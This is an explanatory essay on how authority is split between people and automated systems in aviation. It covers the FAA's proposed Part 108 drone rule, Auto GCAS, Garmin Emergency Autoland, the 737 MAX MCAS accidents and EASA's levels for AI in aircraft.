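The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* limits these flights to 400 feet above the ground and the drones to 1,320 pounds, including their load. Lower-risk operators would need a permit. Operators with bigger fleets or heavier and faster aircraft would need a certificate, which involves a more thorough review.

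The proposal has two main jobs for people, neither of which would require a pilot certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. The flight coordinator is what Boeing calls a supervisor, while the operations supervisor is closer to a chief of operations.

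According to the proposal's preamble, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), the operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the operator's drones. 14 CFR 91.3 uses nearly the same wording for the pilot in command. The FAA would be moving the formal authority a pilot has over one flight to a manager who may not be watching any flights, as part of a wider shift of responsibility from individuals to companies.

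Coordinators would need at least five hours of experience with the make and model in the previous 12 months. They would not need an FAA medical certificate, but they could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

Part 108 may not require a coordinator for every flight. The FAA's fact sheet describes both positions as required for certificated operators, but DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. On that reading, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it if the FAA accepted instructions that didn't call for a coordinator. Part 108 would then allow flights with less human involvement than Boeing and Wisk plan for 2028 to 2032.

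### What a coordinator may command

The proposal requires "simplified user interaction". It would forbid controls that let a coordinator steer continuously, such as a stick, a yoke, pedals, a throttle or the joystick controllers that hobbyists use. It would allow buttons, knobs and touchscreens, but only for simple commands such as changing speed, height or heading.

During the delivery to the garden, a coordinator who noticed a crane could tell the drone to climb or turn, and the drone would work out the rotor speeds and carry out the manoeuvre. If a gust pushed the drone towards a washing line during the drop, the coordinator couldn't steer it away with a joystick. They could order it to climb, but would otherwise depend on its sensors.

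In reasoning quoted by DroneXL, the FAA compares Part 108 with Part 107, the existing rule for most small commercial drones in the US. Part 107 is written for drones flown by hand, so the FAA controls risk mainly by testing pilots' knowledge. Part 108 is written for heavier and more autonomous drones, so it would control risk mainly through the technology. The FAA adds that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, partly because a drone has no responsible person on board to take over.

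These are good reasons to allow automated drones without certified pilots. They are weaker reasons to forbid hand-flying, since an industry's move toward automation doesn't make hand-flying dangerous. The FAA's own staffing rules provide a better reason. If the agency drops the pilot certificate requirement, a coordinator with five hours of experience and no test of flying skill might do more harm than good with a joystick, especially over a link with a delay.

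### The objection about manual control

Industry groups and many operators objected in their comments that the proposal would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations in which skilled pilots keep direct control, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). Those operators could not fall back on the waivers under which they now fly BVLOS, because the FAA also plans to stop issuing them.

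The first complaint is overstated, because a coordinator could still intervene by ordering a turn or a climb. But the coordinator could not fly the drone by hand when its automation malfunctions, for example when a faulty position signal makes it drift while its navigation system registers it as stationary. A skilled pilot with a camera view might save the drone in that situation, whereas a coordinator who ordered a new heading would be relying on the same faulty navigation.

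Manual control is a real safeguard when a pilot inspects a bridge with one drone, because the pilot is already concentrating on it and can take over in a second or two. It is almost useless for a coordinator with ten parcel drones, who would first have to notice which one was in trouble, then understand its surroundings, then fly it. By that time the drone would probably have hit something or recovered.

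A counter-proposal that DroneXL (2025) published in September would leave Part 108 largely as it is and add a separate path for low-risk flights, with a certificated remote pilot in command who flies by hand or uses simple pre-programmed routes. I think this arrangement is better, because the case for automated delivery doesn't depend on banning skilled pilots from inspecting bridges. But the FAA would have the extra work of writing and enforcing two sets of standards.

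A harder problem for the FAA is whether the technology can detect other aircraft as the pilot used to. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* summarises a report on flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The GAO found that most approved operations rely heavily on ADS-B, a radio signal with which aircraft broadcast their position. Many gliders, crop sprayers and helicopters don't have to send it, and much of the equipment that could detect them without it is still too heavy, too expensive or too prone to interference for general use.

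This gap weakens the case for Part 108, but giving a human more control over the drone wouldn't close it. A remote pilot miles away can't see a glider that isn't broadcasting its position either, unless the drone's cameras or a ground radar pick it up. Better sensors, or a requirement that more aircraft broadcast, would fix the problem.

The final rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, AVweb reported. The FAA had missed its September 2024 deadline for the proposal by almost a year. The agency cannot disclose what changes it is considering, so operators don't know whether it will keep the limits on manual control.

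### Reliable Robotics and EHang

Some companies still use pilots after removing them from the aircraft. Reliable Robotics, an American firm, is automating the Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine plane often used for cargo. The aircraft can fly itself, but a fully qualified remote pilot is in command and responsible for it.

This model meets several of the pilots' associations' demands because a trained, accountable person remains in charge of the flight. It also avoids giving a pilot's responsibilities to a supervisor who may lack a pilot's knowledge. Its weak point is the link to the aircraft, because when that link drops, even a highly qualified pilot can do no more than Wisk's supervisor.

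The model loses most, but not all, of the savings from sharing one person among many aircraft. A pilot on the ground can take charge of a flight from another airport as soon as the previous one lands, instead of waiting beside a parked plane or travelling home from it. That could save a good deal of money for small cargo planes that make a few short flights a day, but it wouldn't be nearly enough for a drone carrying a single parcel.

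EHang has gone furthest towards carrying passengers without a pilot on board. China's aviation regulator certified the company's two-seat EH216-S in October 2023 and issued the first operating certificates for it in March 2025, to an EHang subsidiary and a joint venture in Hefei. The certificates allowed pilotless commercial passenger flights while the American companies were still preparing to start with pilots on board. They don't show that a transport network is operating, however, and EHang's flight in Japan was only a demonstration.

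EHang's ground staff have a more direct role than Wisk's, at least in the company's plan. Butterworth-Hayes, citing an older white paper, says a control centre registers and monitors each flight. If there is an incident, the centre can take over the aircraft through a long-distance wireless network and land it at the nearest site. This is closer to the public's idea of a human backup, but it also relies more on the wireless network during an incident, which may damage the aircraft's radio.

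The same white paper says that the platform could control thousands of aircraft at once. This figure must refer to what the computers could coordinate, since each human takeover would occupy somebody until the aircraft landed. A centre with five trained people could presumably handle five incidents at a time, however large the fleet.

### How many aircraft per person

Boeing would let one person supervise up to three aircraft, but the actual number could be lower, depending on studies of human performance and on what the regulator approves. Boeing accepts that supervising several aircraft must first be shown to be at least as safe as existing piloted flight. Wisk has tested how supervisors of several aircraft cope with multiple instructions from air traffic control. It reported that some changes to the controls improved performance significantly but withheld the detailed results, so outsiders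 can't judge whether a limit of three is cautious or optimistic.

The FAA's summary of Part 108 includes no comparable general number. The agency would evaluate proposals to fly several drones case by case, and according to DroneXL, the manufacturer would determine whether one coordinator may oversee more than one. The FAA already approves ratios individually for delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline. A ratio approved for one company is weak evidence of what another could safely do with different drones, software and routes.

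How many aircraft one person can supervise depends as much on the work each flight creates as on the quality of the software. Boeing's supervisors must keep in voice contact with air traffic control, which is hard to do for many aircraft at once. Boeing's concept therefore relies on fixed routes, flights of 30 minutes or less and advance agreements with controllers, so that a normal flight needs few conversations. It also has software check whether each aircraft is keeping to its plan because, Boeing says, "people are poor at simple monitoring functions". Under Part 108, automated data services could keep drones apart, which would remove much of this voice contact. Parcel drones also carry no passengers who might fall ill. One person could therefore reasonably oversee more drones than air taxis, even if both flew equally well.

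Emergencies lower the number of aircraft that each supervisor can oversee in practice. When one air taxi needs a supervisor's full attention, Boeing plans to hand that person's other aircraft to colleagues. Suppose four supervisors are on duty, each with the maximum of three aircraft. If one aircraft has an emergency, its supervisor's other two need a new supervisor, but everyone else is already at the limit. To keep room for a single emergency, the four could take on only ten aircraft between them, so that one supervisor could handle the emergency while the others oversaw three aircraft each. That is an average of two and a half aircraft per supervisor, which reduces the wage savings.

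Even this allowance assumes that emergencies come one at a time. A thunderstorm that closes the landing pads at Tampa would affect every air taxi on its way there, and all the supervisors would have to make decisions at the same time. Requests would queue, and the wait would grow with the size of the fleet. An operator could launch fewer aircraft when storms are likely, or let each aircraft divert on its own if no supervisor answers in time.

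## The case for machines that act alone in an emergency

An aircraft that diverts because no supervisor answers is already acting in the emergency tier. Some engineers and manufacturers argue that the rules should do more than reluctantly allow this tier, because in some emergencies the person cannot respond correctly or in time. A pilot may be unconscious, may be disoriented and feel sure that a diving aircraft is level, or may need five seconds to understand a problem that allows three. Asking for confirmation doesn't help in these cases, because the answer will come too late or not at all.

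Systems that act alone in an emergency have worked in fighter jets and small private aircraft. Advocates of such systems also have to account for the Boeing 737 MAX, on which automation that acted without pilot confirmation helped cause two crashes.

### Automating a whole function

Splitting a task between a person and a machine creates errors of its own. *Cockpit Automation*, from the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists several problems that occur when automation reaches its limits or fails. Crews may struggle to regain control, face tasks beyond their abilities, or not know that anything has failed. In 1992 an Air Inter airliner hit a mountain in France, killing 87 people. The crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, where the same entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent.

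A designer can avoid such errors by giving the machine every task within a function. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on the certification of new aircraft, told the aviation news service The Air Current that specialists call this "vertically applied automation". She considers it generally safer because it reduces or removes the chance of errors in the interaction between human and machine.

Full-authority digital engine control is an everyday example of a machine acting alone. On older piston aircraft, pilots adjust the mixture of fuel and air by hand as they climb into thinner air. With full-authority control, a computer adjusts it throughout the flight. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) notes that the system has no backup mode for controlling the mixture by hand, so pilots have less to learn and fewer chances to make a mistake.

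Engine control is unusually well suited to full automation because the goal is narrow and sensors can measure most of what matters. Landing is harder to automate fully because the decision to land depends partly on things outside the aircraft, such as a truck on the runway. Software that can only touch down therefore does just part of the job. Without a human fallback, the machine must also handle its own failures.

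### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Hard turns can make them black out or lose their sense of which way is up, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice how low the aircraft is. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. It works in five steps:

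1. The computer uses the aircraft's position, speed and performance to predict its path, including the path it would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain around and ahead of the aircraft.
3. If the two are about to meet, it waits until the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground.
4. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
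5. It gives control back to the pilot once the aircraft is at a safe altitude, according to Asia Times.

The pilot can override the system, so Inagaki's rating of level 6, which gives the pilot time to veto the system's action, fits a pilot who is alert enough to pull up first. An unconscious pilot cannot use that veto.

One rescue involved a student who blacked out in a hard turn during training in Arizona. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student to recover, but the F-16 kept diving. Fighter Sweep reported that Auto GCAS took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, a speed at which an aircraft covers about 1,100 feet a second. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and full recovery, and many blackouts last longer than the dive would have. The instructor understood the problem and had a working radio, but couldn't stop the dive. A supervisor on the ground would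 be equally powerless if they could only talk to someone who couldn't respond.

The engineers ranked three requirements for the system in this order: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because an unnecessary 5g pull could throw an F-16 into another aircraft in its formation, and pilots would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting low-level flying. Waiting until the last moment serves all three requirements. A pilot who knows the ground is close will normally have pulled up by then, so an activation is strong evidence that the pilot doesn't know or can't act.

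In its first rescue, Auto GCAS pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the highest count available. That count may be several years old, because the same page describes installations planned for 2020 as future work. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. According to the U.S. Air Force, the aircraft made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in testing that ended in 2010.

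These results are impressive, especially since each rescued aircraft was seconds from the ground. But a count of rescues leaves out needless activations and crashes the system failed to prevent, so we can't tell from it how often Auto GCAS makes the right choice. The task is also unusually clear-cut, because an F-16 about to hit a hillside has one sensible response, while an air taxi with failing motors may have several bad options to choose from.

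The trigger also depends on what the map contains. According to AFRL, Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. A similar system could keep a parcel drone from hitting a hill, but it would miss a crane put up last week unless the drone had sensors that could detect it.

### How Emergency Autoland works

Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, developed Emergency Autoland for a slower kind of emergency. The 1999 crash of a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart inspired the system. The aircraft lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed, killing all six people on board.

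Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), it can also start by itself if the autopilot has had to steady erratic flying for some time or the pilot has done nothing for a long period. Loss of cabin pressure starts a separate emergency descent, by default to 15,000 feet. Autoland then starts unless somebody has switched the descent mode off.

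Before the aircraft starts to fly itself, a short delay lets people on board cancel a mistaken activation. This veto window lasts up to ten seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic activation. The longer delay is possible because an aircraft in steady flight can usually wait that long. Even after the delay, a pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

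Autoland searches for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within fuel range if that is less. It ranks the candidates by factors such as weather, wind and runway length. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it includes only airports with a published satellite-guided approach and ranks those with a control tower higher. It is unlikely to select one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

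The aircraft transmits an emergency code, announces on the radio that it has activated Autoland, and normally flies straight for 25 seconds so controllers can move other traffic. It then flies to the chosen airport, lowers the flaps and landing gear, and uses satellite positioning and a radio altimeter to time the touchdown. After landing, it brakes to a stop on the runway and, on many models, shuts down the engines.

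Autoland cannot break off a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, so it lands even if a vehicle or another aircraft is blocking the runway. The FedEx crew at Austin prevented a disaster by going around. Autoland also cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions, so controllers have to clear the runway and airspace for it. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

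All of this assumes a working aircraft. Autoland doesn't work after a mechanical failure or when the fuel has run out, according to Garmin's website, which Sweeney and Ali (2025) cite in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*. It replaces a missing pilot in a working aircraft, while an air taxi that loses two motors over Tampa Bay has the opposite problem. Autoland's success is good evidence that software can find an airport and land there, but much weaker evidence that it can choose between a field and the water with a few minutes of power left.

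Garmin's system has spread quickly since the FAA first approved it in 2020. More than 2,500 aircraft now carry it, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counted only one recorded activation in a real emergency. Helicopters, which resemble eVTOLs more closely, have no equivalent yet. Skyryse announced plans for one in March 2026 but gave no date, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). The company said that confined landing areas and low-altitude flight had made such systems extremely difficult to deploy, and air taxis will face both.

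### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The plane suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. The emergency descent mode engaged automatically, followed by Autoland, which selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

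Both pilots were conscious and could have cancelled the system, but they left it on. Their company, Buffalo River Aviation, explained that the aircraft was in cloud and ice over mountains and that the crew didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*. The company also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of Garmin's emergency systems, and said the pilots monitored the flight and were ready to take over.

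Meanwhile the aircraft broadcast by radio that its pilot was incapacitated. One broadcast put it two miles from the airport but 19 minutes from landing, because it still had to descend. A pilot on another aircraft heard a crew member report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. The tower controller treated the King Air as if it had no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other aircraft. The King Air landed safely and flew home the next day.

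The false message did no damage because controllers would have made room for the aircraft anyway, but such a message could matter in other emergencies. A controller who believes nobody is flying won't ask a question only the crew could answer, and rescuers will prepare for the wrong problem. Autoland had detected a loss of pressure and received no command to stop. "Pilot incapacitation" was a guess about the cause, and "no pilot input" would have been accurate.

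The crew had trouble correcting it. In a recording from a nearby aircraft, described by The Air Current, one of the King Air's pilots says they could talk only on the emergency frequency. To get the other frequencies back, they would have had to cancel Autoland and fly the aircraft themselves. Garmin had designed the radio controls mainly for frightened passengers and had given less thought to what a conscious pilot might want.

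A reader's comment below Ryan's AVweb article, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, also criticises the flight path. The reader writes that the aircraft stayed at 18,000 feet for about ten minutes while it crossed the mountains, although lower ground to the west would have allowed a faster descent. This is one reader's opinion, but if the account is right, the route was a poor one for anybody without a working mask, whether or not they were conscious.

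After the landing, the FAA said it was investigating, and the NTSB was gathering information to decide whether to investigate too. Neither agency appears to have published a finding since. In June 2026, Garmin told AIN that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event. It is not yet clear from the public record whether the crew was right to leave Autoland on, which is a separate question from who would have been responsible for a crash.

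### Why certification assumed an incapacitated pilot

Airliners have landed themselves in thick fog for decades. Their landing systems have two or three copies of critical equipment and rely on special transmitters at the airport. The target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting all the same requirements would have kept the company's Autoland system out of many small aircraft.

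Garmin argued that an aircraft with no working pilot is probably lost already, so an emergency system would be a great improvement even if it were less reliable than regulators normally require. The FAA and its European counterpart generally agreed. Suppose pilots become incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and the system fails once in every thousand uses. If the two events are independent, they coincide once in a billion flight hours, a standard the system alone comes nowhere near meeting. These numbers are illustrative, because Garmin and the FAA have not said which requirements they relaxed or by how much.

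The calculation changes when a capable pilot uses the system. If that pilot would crash on one landing in 100,000, handing over to a system that fails once in a thousand makes the landing a hundred times more dangerous. The pilots near Denver were somewhere between these cases. They were awake, but they were wearing masks in an iced-up aircraft with an unexplained fault. Nobody has published figures for their risk or Autoland's.

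The approved flight manual for the King Air limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, which the FAA says can be partial, but other descriptions are broader. AIN's *Autoland Garmin's Newest Safety Feature* (2019) also presented it at launch as help for pilots left with no other safe option by bad weather. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies as well. A pilot who had read only the broader descriptions might reasonably switch it on in cloud without knowing that it can't go around, a limit the flight manual doesn't mention either.

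Garmin's argument does not apply to everyday landings by self-flying air taxis. With nobody on board to fly, the software must land the aircraft on every flight, rather than once in a million flight hours. At one failure per thousand landings, a network with 1,000 flights a day would lose about one aircraft a day. Reliable Robotics intends its system for normal use, so it designs the system to meet existing autoland standards as well as the safety requirements for small aeroplanes. A Garmin spokeswoman said in Aerospace America that a system for routine automated landings would be much harder to certify.

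An air taxi could still have a less reliable last resort, such as a parachute or a landing in a field, for rare events. But its designers would first have to show that those events are rare.

### The 737 MAX and a false emergency

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push it down, without needing the pilot's approval. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

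The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 the sensor feeding MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used the trim switch to raise it, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

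Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots faced with a fault like this would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within about four seconds. US House investigators later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing's tests of pilot reactions had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The Lion Air pilots had to work out what was wrong while the control column shook and their instruments disagreed, and the manuals didn't mention MCAS.

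Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut electric power to the motor that moves the tail. A different Lion Air crew had used them the previous day, on the same aircraft with the same fault, with help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to move the tail with the hand wheel. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS activated again.

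Opponents of emergency autonomy can fairly say that MCAS turned a broken sensor into a fatal emergency. The pilots were awake and the aircraft could otherwise fly, so they would probably have landed without the software. Supporters can reply that MCAS was not vertically applied automation, because Boeing automated one movement and left the pilots to diagnose and correct its failures. Dietrich's approach removes that kind of handover. Both arguments are right, but software with full control would also have crashed the aircraft if it relied on one bad sensor. Removing the pilot from a function therefore helps only if the machine can detect when its own information is wrong.

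Boeing redesigned the software to address this weakness. It now compares both sensors and doesn't activate if they differ too much. It acts only once for each high reading, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland* suggested that the accidents may have made the agency more cautious in approving Autoland.

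### Trigger, duration, override and false activation

All three systems act without asking, so independence from human approval can't explain why two have saved aircraft or landed one safely while the third caused crashes. They differ in these respects:

| | Auto GCAS | Emergency Autoland | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A predicted path that meets mapped terrain | A button press, erratic flight, a silent pilot or lost cabin pressure | A high reading from one sensor |
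| Duration | Seconds | Often many minutes | Up to about ten seconds, then again and again |
| Override | A pilot control | One press of the autopilot disconnect button | Trimming stopped it briefly; two switches stopped it fully |
| Harm from a false activation | A violent, unwanted pull-up | An unplanned landing with no lookout for traffic | Repeated dives |

The reliability of an automatic emergency system depends on the evidence that triggers it. Auto GCAS waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, so its timing confirms the danger. MCAS had no such confirmation. Autoland falls between the two, because a pilot who doesn't respond may be unconscious or, as near Denver, may be content to let the system fly. Similarly, when a parcel drone loses its link, its software can detect that commands have stopped arriving, but not whether the operator has fainted or a building is blocking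 the signal.

The longer an aircraft acts alone, the more it needs fresh information and some way to change its plan. The terrain stays the same during a five-second recovery, but a runway can close during a 19-minute approach. Autoland can choose a new airport if the weather changes, but it can't respond to a blocked runway. On an air taxi with a working link, the supervisor could provide both the information and a way to change the plan.

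An override has to work in the conditions where people will need it. Autoland's disconnect button meets IFALPA's demand that pilots can easily take control, but the pilots near Denver would also have benefited from a button that returned control of only the radio. MCAS's override was inadequate even though its switches worked, because pilots first had to diagnose a fault in software they had never heard of. Disengaging also isn't always safe. If a supervisor who can't fly an air taxi by hand cancels its emergency landing, they must give it another destination, or it will have no instructions to follow.

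False activations deserve the most attention because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose an air taxi's emergency landing function activates in a real emergency once in a million flights and by mistake once in 100,000, or ten times as often. If each real activation saves all four passengers, the function does more good than harm only if fewer than one in ten false activations kills everyone on board. The fatality rate for unnecessary landings on a proper pad would be well below that, but the rate for landings in Tampa Bay might not be.

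Designers can therefore let the aircraft act on weaker evidence when its response is mild. A warning from one motor sensor could be enough to send the air taxi to the nearest pad. Before the software brings the air taxi down in the water, it should have independent signs that the motors are failing, such as a loss of height and a change in the electric current they draw.

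## The case for grading a machine's authority by risk

Few people would give the same verdict on Auto GCAS, Emergency Autoland and MCAS. Regulators who take a middle position in the debate would likewise judge each of an aircraft's functions separately, requiring stronger evidence and tighter limits as the machine's authority and potential for harm grow. Software that can divert an air taxi with four people on board would need far more proof than software that suggests a radio frequency. They would hold back some functions until engineers know how to test them.

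The European regulator, EASA, has worked this position out in detail for artificial intelligence. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says the effort put into assuring a system should match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system, a principle it calls proportionality. EASA applies this to software tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output unchecked for something that affects safety.

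The same reasoning applies in flight. Suppose software ranks the landing pads within reach of the air taxi over Tampa Bay. If a pilot checks the weather and the battery charge for each pad before choosing, a mistake in the ranking will probably do no harm. If the aircraft flies to the top pad on the list by itself, the same mistake could put it in the water.

Grading also lets people gain experience with AI where mistakes do little harm. Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first AI applications might be runway overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection. These systems can inform a crew without taking over the flying.

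### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how much a person hands over to them. Its 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, sets out six sublevels. The paper covers machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The hypothetical examples below use the air taxi flight to Tampa.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The software sharpens what the person perceives | A camera system outlines the landing pad on the pilot's display in haze |
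| 1B, cognitive assistance | The software helps the person choose; the person acts | The software recommends a pad, and the pilot decides and flies there |
| 2A, cooperation | The software decides and acts in support of the person's goal; the person can override it at any time | The pilot orders a diversion, and the software picks a way around the storm and flies it |
| 2B, collaboration | The person and the software share a goal and divide the work; the person can override at any time | The software diverts because the battery is draining, while the pilot talks to a sick passenger and can cancel |
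| 3A, safeguarded automation | The software has full authority; a person acts as a safeguard | With nobody at the controls, the aircraft diverts and alerts a supervisor, who can step in |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | The software has full authority and nobody supervises it | The aircraft diverts with nobody watching |

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper, compares 2A to a smart power tool and 2B to a teammate. EASA's current list also has a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information in the background with no link to a decision.

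At Level 1 the person makes every decision and carries out every action, while at Level 2 the software can carry out actions, whether it or the person made the decision. The human-confirmed tier belongs in Level 2 because the machine acts once a person has agreed. Level 2 also includes veto windows and automatic actions that a person can reverse while they are under way.

This makes Level 2 very broad. It covers both aircraft that wait for a human to confirm an action and aircraft that act unless a human vetoes the action in time, although Sheridan and Verplank's older scale separates the two. An operator that describes its aircraft only as "Level 2" hasn't specified what the aircraft does when nobody answers.

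### Where Level 2 ends

EASA distinguishes Level 2 from Level 3 by how much authority the system has. At Level 2, the person hands over part of their authority to the system but keeps full oversight, can override its actions at any time and remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3, the system has full authority to make and implement decisions, either while a person monitors it remotely (3A) or with no involvement from its user (3B).

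At Level 2 a person oversees the machine the whole time, while at 3A the machine runs the operation and the person is a backup. An override button alone doesn't place a system at Level 2, because a person may be able to step in at 3A too. Boeing and Wisk's supervisor isn't expected to supervise emergency responses directly, so the role looks much more like 3A.

The classification affects who is accountable for the flight. EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice, so a pilot who lets Level 2 software fly would be accountable much as a pilot using an autopilot is today. For Level 3, Issue 02 said only that future guidance would have to consider how the transfer of authority affects accountability. In September 2026, EASA still listed who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question for authorities to raise with applicants. Boeing's concept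 keeps the supervisor as pilot in command, so it combines the accountability of Level 2 with a division of work closer to Level 3. Comparing the concept with EASA's levels reveals this mismatch but doesn't resolve it.

A remote supervisor who can override everything has Level 2 control only while the data link works. When it drops, nobody can override anything, and the aircraft is in effect at 3B until the link returns. Regulators could address this by grading each function at the highest level it might reach during a flight, including when the link is down. Very little on an uncrewed air taxi would then stay at Level 2, since most of its functions have to keep working without a link. A pilot on board avoids this problem, which is a better argument for starting with one than any general claim about human judgement.

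### What Issue 02 kept out

The grading covers a system's assurance level as well as its authority. The assurance level sets how strictly a system must be developed and tested, based on how much harm its failure could do. For aircraft systems, the scale starts at A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, followed by B for hazardous failures, C for those with major effects, and D for those with minor effects.

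In Issue 02, EASA said it would initially accept supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples that people have labelled, only below the top two levels. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which a system looks for patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. EASA explained that there was little operating experience with its guidance and that some of the hardest objectives for critical systems had no agreed means of compliance yet.

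In conventional systems, designers can sometimes give a part a lower assurance level because another, independent part backs it up. EASA's Issue 02 ruled out such reductions inside a machine-learning component, so designers cannot use them to get around the limit, at least until regulators have more experience.

These limits would bar machine learning from keeping the air taxi level in a gust, because a failure could kill everyone on board. They would probably also bar it from choosing between a field and a car park after a motor failure. They might allow it to outline the landing pad for a pilot who can also see the pad through the window, if the safety assessment found that a wrong outline would do limited harm.

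None of this restricts automation as such. Conventional, rule-based software already has full authority over rotor speeds, and EASA leaves such software to the existing certification process. If Wisk's deterministic software contains no machine learning, it could therefore have full authority over a diversion without receiving an AI level, though it would still need an assurance level that matched the possible harm.

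The levels would be more useful for dividing decisions between people and machines if regulators applied them to all automation, not only AI. Engineers have good reason to treat trained models differently, because they can trace a hand-written program back to its requirements line by line, whereas a trained model's behaviour depends on its data. But a supervisor who can't stop a diversion is in the same position whichever kind of software chose it. MCAS was not machine learning, so a scheme that grades only AI would not have covered it.

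### The proposed rules of November 2025

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that would turn much of the guidance into detailed specifications. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 but not Level 3. EASA expects it to keep safety at its current level while allowing for innovation.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone operators, summarises the specifications. They would exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. Applicants would place each hazard in one of five severity classes, from fatalities down to no effect, and estimate its likelihood. Severity and likelihood together would determine the assurance level. In the post's example, an automated taxiing system might fall in the middle class and need rigorous testing and a fallback procedure.

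If that summary is right, the limit on harm may be slightly looser than in Issue 02, which excluded hazardous failures as well as catastrophic ones. But the documents use different scales, so the practical effect would depend on how EASA classified particular failures.

Because of the ban on learning in service, if the parcel drone's software handles gusts badly around a new block of flats, the drone can't adjust its own behaviour over the next few deliveries. EASA told the training magazine Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that learning would happen offline and that updates would go through a controlled and documented change process. The drone improves more slowly this way, but it flies with software that engineers have tested.

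The European Cockpit Association objects to the middle of EASA's scale. In comments to Halldale, it cautioned against rules that could be read as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical contexts, and said human operators should remain the only decision-makers. If EASA accepted this, its scale would stop at 1B.

Pilots already accept the limited authority of autopilots and flight computers, so the objection has to rest on learned software being harder to understand and predict. The association makes that argument too, saying that "black box" systems are unsuitable and that AI should meet the same standards as anything else on an aircraft. EASA's cap on harm is a reasonable answer for the most dangerous functions, because it excludes learned software where nobody can yet show that it meets those standards. The cap is a weaker answer for functions in the middle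 of the harm scale, where Level 2 software could act first and leave the pilot to notice a mistake.

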